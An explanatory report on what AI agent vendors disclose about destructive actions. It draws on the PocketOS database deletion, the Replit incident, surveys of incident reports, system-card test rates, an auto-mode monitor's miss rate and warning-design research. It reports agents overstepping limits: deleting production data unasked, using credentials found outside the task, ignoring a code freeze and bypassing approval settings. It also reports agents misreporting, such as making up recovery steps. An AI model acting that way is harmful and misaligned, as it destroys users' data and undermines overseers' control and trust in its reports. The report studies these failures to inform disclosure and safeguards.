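# What AI agent vendors must tell customers about destructive actions

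## What can an AI agent destroy, and what decides how far the damage spreads?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act on files, accounts and services. A tool is any program the model can run by writing a request in a fixed format: a file editor, a web browser, a database, or the shell, which runs typed commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the model writes a request, a surrounding program called the harness carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes its next request. Some sessions repeat this cycle hundreds of times. Most agents that work on a user's own machine are coding agents, and they have millions of users. Some have deleted production databases (the live data on which a business runs), backups and personal files. Those losses raise the question of what vendors must tell customers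 beforehand, and which information would make a difference.

Several companies are usually involved in providing and using an agent. The vendor sells or supplies it. The model maker, which may be a different company, trains the language model inside it. The deployer is the customer, usually a business, that connects the agent to its own systems and sets its permissions. To do that, the deployer supplies credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that allow whoever presents them to act in a service. A destructive action deletes, overwrites or disables something of value, whether or not anyone can undo it. An agent's reach is everything it could destroy with the credentials and tools available to it, including those that nobody meant it to use.

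Deployers often restrain an agent with written instructions ("never delete anything without asking"), which the model may fail to follow. Software applies an enforced limit regardless of what the model outputs. An example is a database account without permission to delete. With an approval prompt, the harness pauses and asks a person to allow or deny one action. The software enforces the pause, but the protection depends on the person's answer.

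A disclosure is any information a vendor gives about risk, and it can reach the customer at four moments. At purchase, it appears in marketing, documentation and contract terms. At setup, it appears when the customer chooses permissions and creates credentials. During use, it appears in approval prompts and other on-screen messages. After the sale, it appears in notices about faults and incidents the vendor has since learned of. Different people may read the disclosures at each moment, so the engineer who creates the credentials may never have opened the contract a manager signed.

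### The PocketOS loss of April 2026

PocketOS is a small company whose software runs reservations, payments and customer records for car rental firms. It used a coding agent from the vendor Cursor that ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and the cloud provider Railway hosted its database. PocketOS's founder, Crane, published an account of the data loss, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, on X on 25 April 2026, the day after it happened.

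The agent was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes as a test version of the software where developers can safely try changes. When it encountered a credential mismatch, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's unit of storage, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. To do this, it needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands. A token is a digital key that shows a program has permission to act. The agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but Railway's system accepted it and deleted the volume after a single request, without asking for confirmation. The deletion, which took nine seconds by Crane's count, erased the live database and PocketOS's backups.

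When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote a much-quoted confession saying it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because, as Live Science points out, such text follows patterns in the training data and the conversation. The confession does quote one of the agent's standing rules, and Crane confirms that the wording fits both Cursor's documented instructions and PocketOS's own. The rule forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Git tracks versions of code, so read literally, the rule did not cover a request to a cloud provider. Even if it did, it was only an instruction, with no mechanism to enforce it.

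The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than thirty hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the rest.

The deleted data was recovered. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Crane announced the recovery on the Sunday and credited Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, with restoring the data within 30 minutes of finding out. Those 30 minutes must count from a later contact, since Crane had also written that he alerted Cooper on X within ten minutes of the loss and got a reply. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*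 (2026) describes the data as restored "apparently in full". The loss had seemed permanent but ended up causing about two days of disruption, which Crane could not have known on the Saturday.

Railway gave its own account a few days later in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab wrote that the token had account-wide access, the broadest kind Railway offers. Narrower kinds existed, but the page for creating tokens "didn't make it obvious which one to pick". A volume deletion made in Railway's dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but one made through the API took effect immediately. Railway also kept "disaster backups" at another site, and the deletion had only made the customer's backups look unavailable. The company has since given API deletions the same 48-hour delay, delayed the deletion of backups too, and promised to rework the token page.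 Cooper was less contrite in a statement to ABC News, blaming a "rogue customer AI" that held a fully permissioned token and called an old endpoint. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, and Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from either after the data was recovered. The public account of the causes therefore comes only from the customer and the cloud provider, and each had a reason to blame someone else.

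Crane and Abdelwahab disagree on one point, whether Railway's tokens could be restricted. Crane wrote that they could not and that every token was "effectively root", meaning it had unrestricted access. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace or a single project, plus a separate login scheme for third-party apps with finer permissions. The dispute hardly matters for disclosure, because both agree that the person creating the token got no clear notice of what it could do.

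Crane says outright that PocketOS had no idea of the token's powers. The other entries below follow from what he and Railway wrote afterwards.

| Fact that mattered | Where it stood before the loss | Company best placed to state it |
|---|---|---|
| The token for web domains could also delete volumes | No warning at token creation, by Crane's account | Railway |
| Deletion through the API was immediate, without the dashboard's 48-hour delay | The API documentation warned of permanent deletion | Railway |
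| Deleting a volume also removed its backups | A caveat in the documentation on backups | Railway |
| Off-site disaster backups existed | Crane could get no answer about recovery for over 30 hours | Railway |
| The agent might look for credentials outside its task and use them | Crane mentions no such warning | Cursor |
| The agent's safety rules were instructions and might fail | Crane quotes Cursor documentation that described guardrails against destructive actions | Cursor |

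Two of these facts were public. The sentence "Wiping a volume deletes all backups" is still on Railway's *Backups* page, as the second of three caveats at the end, after the pricing and size limits. Railway's staff had also explained the difference between the dashboard and the API to at least one other customer who lost data. On the company's support forum, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*, described deleting the wrong production volume through the same API call on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS's loss. An employee replied that the deletion was permanent, quoted the API documentation, and added that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. This information was absent from the page where PocketOS created the token. Crane says that if the company had known, "we would never have stored it". That is hindsight, but it concerns one specific and easy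 act, so it is easier to believe than a general claim that the company would have been more careful.

The right-hand column of the table complicates any duty placed on agent vendors. Cursor could hardly have known what a particular Railway token gave access to, or where Railway kept its backups. But it could have known how its own product behaves when a task stalls, and whether anything other than written instructions would prevent the agent from deleting data. Crane told ABC News that he had thought they were protected.

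### What 290 public reports contain

The broadest evidence on how agents damage files comes from Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports, dated from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from issue pages on GitHub, where many software projects keep their code and bug reports. The rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US National Vulnerability Database. The 290 exclude duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They comprise 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 demonstrations of an attack and 83 weaknesses without demonstrated impact. The researchers first read 100 reports by hand and used them to define their labels. An AI agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers checked its labels against their own on the first 100 and reviewed the rest by hand.

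The harm figures come from the 207 incidents and attack demonstrations, and each percentage excludes reports that did not give the relevant detail. Overwriting was the most common operation, at 44 percent. Agents emptied files or replaced working source code with placeholder text. Deletion made up 39 percent and included entire drives and home directories. The remaining 17 percent were leaks of passwords and keys, which are harmful but not destructive in the sense used above. A customer warned only that an agent "may delete files" has not been told about overwriting, which is more common and can be harder to spot because the file is still there.

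In 42 percent of the reports, the harm went beyond the project folder where the user started the agent. It affected system files (15 percent), the user's other files (14 percent) and secrets (13 percent). One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell reads an unquoted tilde as the name of that directory. Agents can have legitimate reasons to work outside the folder, since programs read settings stored elsewhere and installers write to shared locations. But customers can't assume that any damage will stay inside it.

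In the reports that recorded whether the user got the data back, 40 percent of cases were unrecoverable, with 23 percent total losses and 17 percent partial ones, such as the loss of work not yet saved to version control. Recovery took substantial effort in another 29 percent and was easy in 31 percent. Most users (83 percent) noticed the damage at once. In 68 percent of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had happened, and in 11 percent it gave a false account, for instance by making up recovery steps.

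The researchers traced causes to the model, the harness and the user, often to more than one of them in the same report. The model contributed to 168 reports. In 56 of these, it did not follow explicit instructions, sometimes because the harness had dropped them when condensing a long session. Incomplete guardrails in the harness contributed to 218 reports. The user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically, a setting many users call "YOLO mode". In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks like routine installation, but approving it allows whatever the script contains to run.

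Zhong and colleagues count both patterns as user-side causes. But they also say users switch approvals off because a session can bring hundreds of prompts, which experiments on approvals can test. The vendor alone designs the unreadable prompt. A deployer could reasonably say that 31 of the failures attributed to users were failures of disclosure.

These reports can't be used to calculate an incident rate. People tend to post about large or unusual losses, and programmers are overrepresented on GitHub. The reports name Claude Code 97 times and Cursor 37 times, but that doesn't show that either product is more dangerous, because the counts aren't adjusted for the number of users or how readily they report problems publicly. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, has the same limitation. It draws on more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026 and verifies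 344 cases of damage by agents in businesses, 188 of them with no outside attacker. Dividing 344 by 7,200 gives a share of public reports, but a deployer would want to know how many sessions in a million end in a destructive action nobody requested. Vendors are the most likely to have the session totals needed to calculate that.

### What determines the reach

The cases help explain why one mistake takes an afternoon to fix and another destroys a company's records. What an agent can reach depends on its credentials and how environments are separated, and its speed determines whether anyone can step in. How much of the damage lasts depends on whether the agent's actions can be reversed and whether there are backups.

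Credentials are the first factor in how far the damage spreads. An agent on a user's machine runs with that user's privileges and can read keys stored on the disk, so the permissions a deployer deliberately grants are only a minimum. PocketOS gave its agent a staging task, but the agent could also act on everything a forgotten token gave access to. Narrower tokens would help, though perhaps less than Railway's account implies. According to Abdelwahab, workspace and project tokens restrict where the holder can act, but only the login scheme for third-party apps restricts which actions the holder can take. A project token created to manage the live site's domains might still have let the agent delete that site's volume. Permissions can also remain in place after the task that required them. In one report that Zhong and colleagues collected, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so the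 agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

An incident in July 2025 had already shown why environments need to be separated. Fortune reported that the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an agent from the coding platform Replit when it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. This happened during a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to rule out any change. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted production data, which "should never be possible", and the company began to separate development and production databases automatically. Unlike the freeze, a separation enforced by software does not depend on the agent following instructions.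 PocketOS did have a staging environment, but its token also worked in production, so the separation did not restrict the agent.

Whether a deletion can be undone can depend on how it is made. Railway delayed deletions made in its dashboard by 48 hours, but not those made through its API. A deployer who had learned the product through the dashboard would have misjudged what an agent could do to it. Zhong and colleagues tested a more thorough remedy, a file system that holds back all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage. In the other 3, the changes remained on hold and the user could still reject them. The file system covers only local files, so it would not have recalled PocketOS's request to Railway.

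A backup helps only if it survives the event that destroys the original. In two incidents from the autumn of 2026, the difference in outcome came from the backups, not from anything about the agent. In October the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported, citing its sources, that an agent with access to a production company's server had deleted the finished edit of a season of the reality show *The Challenge Sverige*. The cause is in dispute. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, quotes the programme director of the broadcaster TV4, who denied that an "AI agent that acted independently" was responsible and said the real problem was a backup that did not work. The raw footage survived, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, but the company has to edit the whole season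 again. In the other incident, Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that Claude, asked to renumber pages for the University of Chicago law professor William Baude, deleted a year of lecture notes and the current syllabus. The file-storage service Dropbox still had copies.

The speed of the PocketOS loss, nine seconds, is not unusual. In September 2026 a developer alleged that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds, or about 470 files a second. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes that the claim comes from a Reddit post its writer has since removed, so the exact numbers deserve some doubt, but a rate of that order is ordinary for a computer. A person watching the screen cannot read a warning and react in time, so a warning can only prevent the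 loss if it arrives before the command runs. A warning about what a stored token can do therefore has to come at setup.

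## What do vendors tell their customers today?

A customer might learn about destructive actions from the model's system card, the vendor's product pages, the name of a setting, a permission screen or the contract. This wording helps a deployer only if it offers something to act on: what the agent could destroy (the target), when that becomes more likely (the conditions), whether anyone could undo it, or how often it happens (the rate). Railway's caveat about volumes and backups, for instance, named a target and implied that the customer could not restore from a copy. Agent vendors more often describe conditions. A few publish rates, but these take some effort to find and interpret.

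### System cards

A system card is a document, often very long, in which a company describes how it tested a model and what it found. In the opening overview of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI calls the model "significantly less likely to perform misaligned and potentially destructive actions" than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Misaligned here means contrary to what the user wanted or had authorised, and "data loss" is one of the examples. OpenAI used the same wording in its launch-day summary. Someone who reads only the overview or the summary learns that the new model is better than the old one, but not how often either model destroys anything.

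The rates appear much later in the card. OpenAI tested its models in realistic office applications, such as email, project management and sales software. It deliberately made mistakes likely by using ambiguous instructions and similar-looking resources, but every task could be completed safely. The rate of destructive actions was 2.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.0 percent for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI then repeated the test with its confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to stop and ask the user, which ordinary users get by default. With the policy, the rate was 0.0 percent for all four models in the comparison.

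A deployer should not take that zero as a guarantee, because OpenAI does not give the number of tasks behind it. Zero failures in 100 tasks, for example, would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 percent. OpenAI reports a separate rate for disabling a service, which is also destructive in the sense used above. That rate was 0.3 percent for GPT-6 Astra with the policy on. The policy is an instruction to the model, not an enforced limit. Even with the policy on, GPT-6 Astra's rate of unauthorised transactions was 4.3 percent.

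OpenAI also estimated how the model would behave in everyday coding work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had the new model redo the final turn of each while another language model simulated the tools' responses. An automated monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra 34 times at severity 3 or higher, or about once per 1,600 tasks, compared with 73 times for GPT-5.6 Sol. Severity 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as disabling monitoring, uploading sensitive files or deleting cloud data without asking. None of the four cases OpenAI describes is a deletion, so it is unclear how many of the 34 flags involved destroying anything. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about risk inside the company more than a measure of what customers will experience.

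Two other findings in the card are closer to what happened at PocketOS, where the agent ran into a credential problem and used a token it found elsewhere. In one test, the model met a barrier it should have respected, such as an access-denied error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64 percent of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19 percent. Most of the situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without its wider safeguards. In the coding simulation, the monitor flagged GPT-6 Astra more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, although it flagged GPT-6 Astra less often overall. A deployer could act on either finding by removing credentials the agent doesn't need from any machine it uses.

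Anthropic is blunter in words, at least in its summaries. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, it wrote that the model "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals. "Sometimes" could mean one session in ten or one in a million. The sentence is also easy to miss because it appears in the summary's paragraph on alignment, while the paragraph headed "Agentic safety" deals with malicious attacks. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used the same heading to cover misuse, influence operations and prompt injection (planting instructions in material the agent will read). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also lists influence campaigns and prompt injection among the topics under that heading in the company's newest card, released in November for Mythos 5.2. A customer who turned to "Agentic safety" to find out whether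 an agent might delete the wrong folder would mostly read about attackers.

Another weakness of system cards is that the company selling an agent may not be the one that wrote the card. Anthropic has said that its card for Claude Opus 4.6 documented a pattern of "overeager" behaviour, in which the model takes initiatives the user did not intend. PocketOS's agent ran on that model, but PocketOS had bought the agent from Cursor.

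### The 2025 AI Agent Index

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic count of what vendors publish. It documents 30 agents as they stood on 31 December 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. To qualify, an agent had to be publicly available, able to change things on a computer and able to work through a general task with little supervision. It also needed a large public following or a prominent developer. The index excludes tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, but includes Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because people can use it for general tasks. The 30 agents are made up of 12 chat applications, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents to automate their work.

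The researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, or 1,350 in total, from public documents, websites, demos and correspondence with the developers. They did not test how the agents behaved. Seven of the researchers divided the fields by expertise, and at least one colleague reviewed each entry. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents.

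Eight of the Index's fields for each agent cover safety, evaluation and social impact. The Index found no public information for 135 of those 240 entries (56 percent), compared with 92 of the 1,110 entries in its other fields (8 percent). So these companies do document their products, but they leave out much more of the information a cautious deployer would most want.

| What the researchers looked for | Result among 30 agents |
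|---|---|
| Results of internal safety tests | 25 disclosed none |
| Information on testing by third parties | None found for 23 |
| A system card for the agent itself, not just its model | 4 had one |
| Scores on tests of capability | 9 reported them |
| Isolation of the agent from the rest of the system | Documented for 9 |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | Documented for 20 |

The four agents with their own system cards were ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Staufer and colleagues say there were two in one passage, but name the same four in two others.) Tests of the model alone don't cover the tools, permissions and harness around it.

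Products sold to businesses had the biggest gaps. For platforms used to build workplace agents, 66 percent of the safety entries were empty, compared with 44 percent for chat applications. Vendors of these platforms tend to publish security certifications instead, which give customers some information about how the company protects data but very little about whether an agent will delete the wrong records. HubSpot, for example, named the firm that tested its Breeze agents by trying to break into them, but did not publish the method or results.

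These counts show whether information exists, not how good it is. The average completed entry is 14 words long, and each entry counts the same whether or not it would change a deployer's mind. Claude Code was the only agent with an entry in all eight safety fields, but none of those fields is specifically about destructive actions. Some vendors may also tell large customers more in private. The Index is a year old, and OpenAI, at least, has since published rates for destructive actions in its September card. The first edition, for 2024, covered more systems in less depth, so comparing the two editions doesn't give a clean measure of whether disclosure is improving.

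### Product pages and the names of settings

Few customers will read a system card before they start work, but they do have to choose settings. By default, Claude Code asks for approval before it changes a file or runs a command. Users can turn off all of these prompts with an option called "--dangerously-skip-permissions". They have to type the warning to use the option, whereas they could miss a warning in the documentation. But the name doesn't include any facts a deployer could act on. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, an Anthropic product announcement, adds that skipping permissions "can result in dangerous and destructive outcomes" and is not for use outside isolated environments, which is a condition customers can act on.

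Anthropic's announcement introduces an alternative called auto mode, in which a second model checks actions before they run and blocks those it classifies as risky. OpenAI offers a similar option in Codex called Auto-review. Both settings let a model approve actions that would otherwise go to a person, but neither name contains a warning. Anthropic does tell customers that auto mode reduces the risk without removing it, and it still recommends isolated environments. The announcement lists "mass deleting files" as something the check looks for. It also warns that risky actions may still get through when the request is ambiguous or the model has too little information about the customer's systems, but it doesn't give a rate for how often this happens.

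Anthropic published the rate in a separate article for engineers, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which is the most informative of the disclosures compared here. It lists things that Anthropic's own agents had put at risk, including shared code branches and a production database, and identifies some losses as irreversible.

| Disclosure | Target | Conditions | Can it be undone? | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
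| OpenAI, overview of the GPT-6 Astra card | "Data loss" | Browsing and office work | No mention | Only "less likely" than the older model |
| OpenAI, test results in the same card | No specific target | With and without the confirmation policy | No mention | 0.0 percent, number of tasks not given |
| Anthropic, summary of the Mythos 5 card | None | While pursuing a user's goals | No mention | "Sometimes" |
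| Anthropic, auto mode announcement | Files | Ambiguous requests, missing context | No mention | None |
| Anthropic, engineering article | Code branches, databases, cloud storage | Several, with examples | Yes, for some losses | 17 percent of overreaching actions missed |

Anthropic describes auto mode on two pages written for different readers. An administrator deciding whether to allow it across a company would probably read the announcement, which has instructions for administrators but no failure rate. Customers who read the engineering article learn that auto mode is "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", a much clearer limit than a general statement that some risk remains.

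### A measured failure rate: 17 percent of 52 actions

Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases from employees' sessions in which Claude Code had tried to do more than the user authorised. In each case, either the employee had refused the action at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards. The check would have let 17 percent of these actions through. The sample is small because each case requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in real work and someone to record it.

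In Anthropic's other tests, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees and missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. Anthropic called the 17 percent "the honest number", even though the 5.7 percent looks better and comes from a sample nearly twenty times as large. The gap between the two figures shows how much a vendor's choice of test can affect the rate that a customer sees. It doesn't prove that artificial tests are too easy, because the two figures measure different kinds of behaviour.

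Anthropic does not say how many of the 52 actions got through, but nine would be 17.3 percent, which fits the reported rate. With nine misses, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 8 to 30 percent (exact binomial method), so the check could plausibly miss as few as one overreaching action in twelve or as many as almost one in three. Anthropic would need about 220 cases to know the rate to within 5 percentage points either way.

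Nine is an inference, however, and another published figure doesn't match any whole number of misses. For an earlier stage of the check, Anthropic reports a miss rate of 6.6 percent on the same 52 actions, but three misses would be 5.8 percent and four would be 7.7 percent. Anthropic most likely averaged several runs. That would barely narrow the interval, because rerunning the check adds no new actions.

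The interval accounts only for chance, and the true uncertainty is probably wider. Anthropic adjusted part of the check to perform well on these same 52 actions, so it may do worse on new ones. Several of the actions may also resemble one another, which would make them less informative than 52 independent cases. The sample excludes any overreach that nobody noticed. Everyone involved worked at Anthropic, on Anthropic's systems, while a car rental business has different systems and probably gives its agent different instructions. The check also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic has released several newer models since.

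Even a perfectly measured miss rate would not tell a deployer how often to expect a loss. The 17 percent applies only once the agent has already tried to overreach, so the deployer also needs to know how often that happens:

overreaching actions that get through = overreaching actions attempted × miss rate

If agents attempted 1,000 such actions in a million sessions, a miss rate of 17 percent would let 170 through, or roughly 80 to 300 given the confidence interval. With only 100 attempts, 17 would get through. Anthropic's article doesn't give the number of attempts per session, and a tenfold error in guessing it would affect the estimate more than the uncertainty in the miss rate. Not every action that gets through destroys something, because the category also includes using credentials meant for another task and sharing files outside the company. Anthropic does not break the 52 down by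 type.

Claude Code can also edit files inside the project folder without this check, on the reasoning that users can review those edits through version control. That is reasonable for work already saved to version control, but it does little to protect work that isn't. Overwriting was the most common form of damage in the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, so a deployer would do well to save work to version control before letting the agent edit it.

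A deployer can conclude that the check stops most of the overreaching actions that Anthropic's employees caught, but almost certainly misses more than one in twenty. That makes auto mode much safer than turning every check off, but unsuitable as the only protection for a database with no separate backup. Anthropic reaches much the same conclusion, and describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully reviews each action by hand.

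### What five agents let users see and set

Permission screens reach customers at a better time than any article does, because the agent has not yet acted. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed the permission settings of five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. Three were from OpenAI: ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode; its agent mode, which controls a browser on a remote computer; and Codex. The other two were Anthropic's Claude chatbot and Claude Cowork, a desktop agent that works with the user's files.

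| Agent | What the user could set | What the user could not see or control |
|---|---|---|
| Claude chatbot | "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked" for each permission | Under "Needs approval", Claude sometimes approved an action itself without notice |
| Claude Cowork | Access to a folder, including permission to delete files | The app offered no way to withdraw access within a session |
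| ChatGPT, chat mode | Approval or refusal of each action that needed permission | No way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | No permissions for the remote browser | No chance to approve or refuse what the agent did there |
| Codex | Approval of actions, or Auto-review, which was off by default | Auto-review covered every tool in the session or none |

The Claude chatbot's behaviour is the most relevant to disclosure because its "Needs approval" label was wrong. With that setting selected, Claude created an email draft without asking, and technical data in the browser marked the request as needing no approval. When the researchers asked why, the chatbot replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. An email draft is harmless, but a user who chose the same setting for a tool that deletes records would reasonably expect to be asked first, and could rule out automatic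 approval only by disabling the tool.

A user who lets Cowork delete files in a folder can't revoke that permission inside the app. New sessions start without it, but old ones stay in the history and regain their access when the user reopens them. Michael and Roesner found no permanent fix other than using the operating system's own controls or uninstalling the app. PocketOS's forgotten token was similarly dangerous because it still granted access. Labeling the permission "until you delete this session" would at least tell the user how long it lasts.

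The documentation for ChatGPT's agent mode is hard to reconcile with what researchers saw. Staufer and colleagues, using public information available at the end of 2025, recorded that the agent needs the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Michael and Roesner could not set any permissions for its browser and saw it open Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT needed permission to do this when it worked locally. Both accounts may be accurate, since they are months apart and concern different actions. Even so, a customer who had read about the approvals might have expected the agent to ask before opening a mailbox.

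The review covers two companies, and both change their products often, so some of these details may already be out of date. The wording of the choices may last longer. Users can learn from "Always allow" and "Needs approval" who will decide, but not what the agent could delete with their permission or whether anyone could recover it.

### Contracts

The contract is the only disclosure that a business customer formally accepts, and it usually contains the least information about the agent. Under standard terms for online software, the vendor tends to supply the product "as is", without promising that it is free of errors or fit for the customer's purpose. The terms also tend to cap the vendor's total liability, often at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. They commonly exclude liability for indirect losses, such as lost profits, and make the customer responsible for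 activity on its own account.

The cap matters most when a cheap tool has access to valuable data. A deployer that pays $200 a month for a coding agent pays $2,400 a year. If the agent destroyed records that cost $50,000 to rebuild, a cap of twelve months' fees would leave the deployer to bear more than 95 percent of the loss, even if it could prove the vendor was at fault.

A clause on account activity makes sense when the people using the account are employees, whom the customer chooses and supervises. An agent also acts with the customer's credentials, but it may do things nobody at the company asked for. Staufer and colleagues point out that the business deploying such an agent cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves, and the platform cannot foresee every way customers will use it. The clause determines which of them is responsible for a deletion, to the extent that a court will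 enforce it, but it doesn't help the deployer prevent one.

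## What makes people notice, understand and obey a warning?

A warning can prevent a loss only if the right person notices it, understands it and acts differently because of it, whereas a contract clause can shift the loss to a customer who never read it. Researchers have tested warnings on product labels for decades, and later on web browsers and phones. Experiments with AI agents are newer and smaller, so much of the evidence below comes from browsers, where researchers could watch what people did as well as ask them.

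### The stages a warning has to get through

The usual framework is the Communication-Human Information Processing (C-HIP) model. *Research-based guidelines for warning design and evaluation* (Wogalter, Conzola and Smith-Jackson, 2002) describes it as a path from a source (here, the vendor) through a channel (a contract, web page or prompt) to a receiver. In the model, the receiver must first pay attention, which means noticing the warning and looking at it long enough to read it. The receiver must then understand the warning, believe it, be motivated enough to make some effort, and act on it.

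A warning can fail at any of these stages. Railway's sentence about volumes and backups failed at the first because it was in the documentation, not on the page where PocketOS created its token. Cursor's description of its guardrails may have made warnings less effective at later stages, because a customer who thinks the product already prevents destructive actions has less reason to believe or act on a general caution.

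If every stage is necessary, the share of people who act on a warning is the product of the shares who get past each stage. If 80 percent of the people who reach each of the five stages get past it, 0.8⁵, or 33 percent, will act on the warning. Rewriting the text so that everyone understands it would raise the total only to 41 percent. If only 17 percent of people notice the warning, no wording can bring the total above 17 percent. This is a simplification, because people sometimes do the safe thing without understanding why, and a designer can make that more likely.

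### Interrupting people

*You've Been Warned* (Egelman, Cranor and Hong, 2008) compared warnings that interrupt people with warnings that don't. The researchers invited 60 people to what they described as a study of online shopping. Participants bought cheap items from Amazon and eBay with their own credit cards, then checked their email. The researchers had sent them phishing messages, which imitate a trusted company to steal passwords. The messages linked to fake login pages.

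Participants saw one of three browser warnings or none, depending largely on the browser they already used. Firefox dimmed the fake page and put a box over it that let the user leave or continue. Internet Explorer had two warnings. One replaced the whole page and recommended closing it. The other was passive, a small box with no recommendation and no choice except to dismiss it.

| Warning | Participants | Read a warning in full | Understood what it meant | Entered details on a fake site |
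|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox, interrupting | 20 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
| Internet Explorer, interrupting | 20 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Internet Explorer, passive | 10 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| None | 10 | Not applicable | Not applicable | 9 |

The passive warning was ineffective. It could take five seconds to appear, and anyone already typing dismissed it by accident. Six of the ten people in the passive-warning group missed it at least once.

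Firefox's warning and Internet Explorer's interrupting warning both forced people to stop, so attention doesn't explain the gap between them. Half of the Internet Explorer group said they had seen the warning before, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group. Internet Explorer used a similar screen for a less serious problem, and some participants confused the two ("Oh, I always ignore those"). Nearly everyone who ignored a warning said they hadn't trusted it. One person who did trust it decided the danger couldn't be serious, "since it gave me the option of still proceeding". An agent's approval prompt gives users that option too, with its "Allow" button, and some may draw the same conclusion.

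The groups were small and participants mostly chose their own browser, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But the difference between 0 of 20 and 9 of 10 is too large to be due to chance.

People in a laboratory may take risks they would avoid at home, or want to finish the task they came for. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) avoided both problems by recording what Firefox and Chrome users did after 25.4 million real warnings. The warnings filled the page and interrupted the user. They covered malware, phishing and SSL errors. An SSL error means the browser can't confirm that it has a secure connection to the right site. Adherence here is the share of warnings after which the user did not continue to the site.

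| Type of warning | Adherence in Firefox | Adherence in Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 92.8% | 76.8% |
| Phishing | 90.9% | 82.0% |
| SSL error | 67.0% | 29.8% |

People do obey warnings, but interrupting them isn't enough to ensure it. False alarms probably explain part of the range. Malware and phishing warnings were almost always right, while many SSL warnings came from badly configured but harmless sites, so ignoring them was often reasonable. The two browsers' SSL figures also reflect more than the design of their warnings. Chrome blocked some important sites outright, so its count left out the warnings people were most likely to obey. Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 points of the 37-point gap. Firefox also remembered a user's exceptions, whereas Chrome repeated the warning on every visit.

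Requiring extra clicks seemed to deter few people from bypassing browser warnings. Chrome users had to click twice to get past a malware warning and Firefox users only once, yet Chrome users obeyed the warning less often. About 85 percent of the people who reached Firefox's final SSL confirmation clicked through it. Akhawe and Felt suggest that people make one decision when they see a warning, then click whatever they must to carry it out. A second "Are you sure?" before an agent deletes something may therefore add less protection than its designer expects.

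Technical skill didn't reliably make people more careful. Linux users continued past 34.8 percent of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9 percent for Windows users, although the pattern reversed for Chrome's malware warnings. Using Linux is only a rough sign of expertise, but a vendor of coding agents shouldn't assume that programmers need less protection.

### Naming the hazard, the consequence and the way out

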